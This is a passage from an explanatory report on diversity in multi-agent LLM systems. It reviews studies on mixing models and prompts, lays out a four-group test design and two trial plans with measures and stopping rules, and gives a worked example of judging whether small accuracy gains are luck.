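Varying both the models and their instructions looks more promising. On a formal logic test, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mix of models did better than the best single model, even when that model's agents also had varied prompts. This evidence comes from one narrow test whose questions have correct answers.

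Evidence from open-ended work is more limited. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, interdisciplinary groups produced the least varied ideas of any group type when all agents used one model, but the most varied on average when the models differed. With only five topics per group type, the differences among the mixed-model groups could be due to chance. In conversations without a task, Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including mixed model families, different prompts and removing the agents' long-term memory. None reliably widened the range of ideas, but the team tested each one separately, so a combination might still work.

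A fair test of two remedies needs four groups: one with neither remedy, two with one remedy each, and one with both. If the first remedy alone adds four points and both together add five, the second adds only one point to the first's effect, regardless of how much it adds alone.

### Two trial plans

These plans start with one remedy for each kind of job. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not tested thresholds.

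| | Long open-ended exchange | Team answering checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Two agents develop ideas for a museum exhibition | Several agents answer 200 questions about tax rules |
| Baseline | 40 untreated conversations, two from each of 20 briefs | An independent-sample vote with the same models at a matched budget |
| First remedy | Every eight messages, a checker compares the latest ones with the brief and names any specific departure | When the first answers disagree, the agents consult the relevant document |
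| Measure | Usable ideas, fit with the brief, and total cost | Accuracy, right answers lost, wrong answers corrected, and total cost |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the brief is complete, when 20 messages add no usable idea, or at 100 messages | Stop when the document settles the question, when agents only swap answers, or after two rounds |
| Remove the remedy if | Final results are no better than in untreated conversations, after allowing for the chance difference | Accuracy on new questions is no higher than the vote's |

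In the open-ended trial, the person counting usable ideas shouldn't know which conversations had the remedy. Embedding distance should only be a secondary measure. When Kong and colleagues trained one model to be more varied, its conversations moved farther apart, but only because each repeated different nonsense.

The question-answering trial should measure how often agents change their answers, not how strongly they say they disagree. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, hostile instructions cut the share of replies reporting strong agreement from 71–96% to 10–19%, but agents still rarely changed their chosen option. The developer should also look up a random sample of unanimous answers, because the agents may all make the same mistake.

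Small gains can easily be luck. If the remedy corrects 12 of the 200 answers and breaks 4, a result at least that favorable would occur about 4% of the time if the remedy did nothing. If it corrects 9 and breaks 7, the developer should test more questions before adding the extra step.
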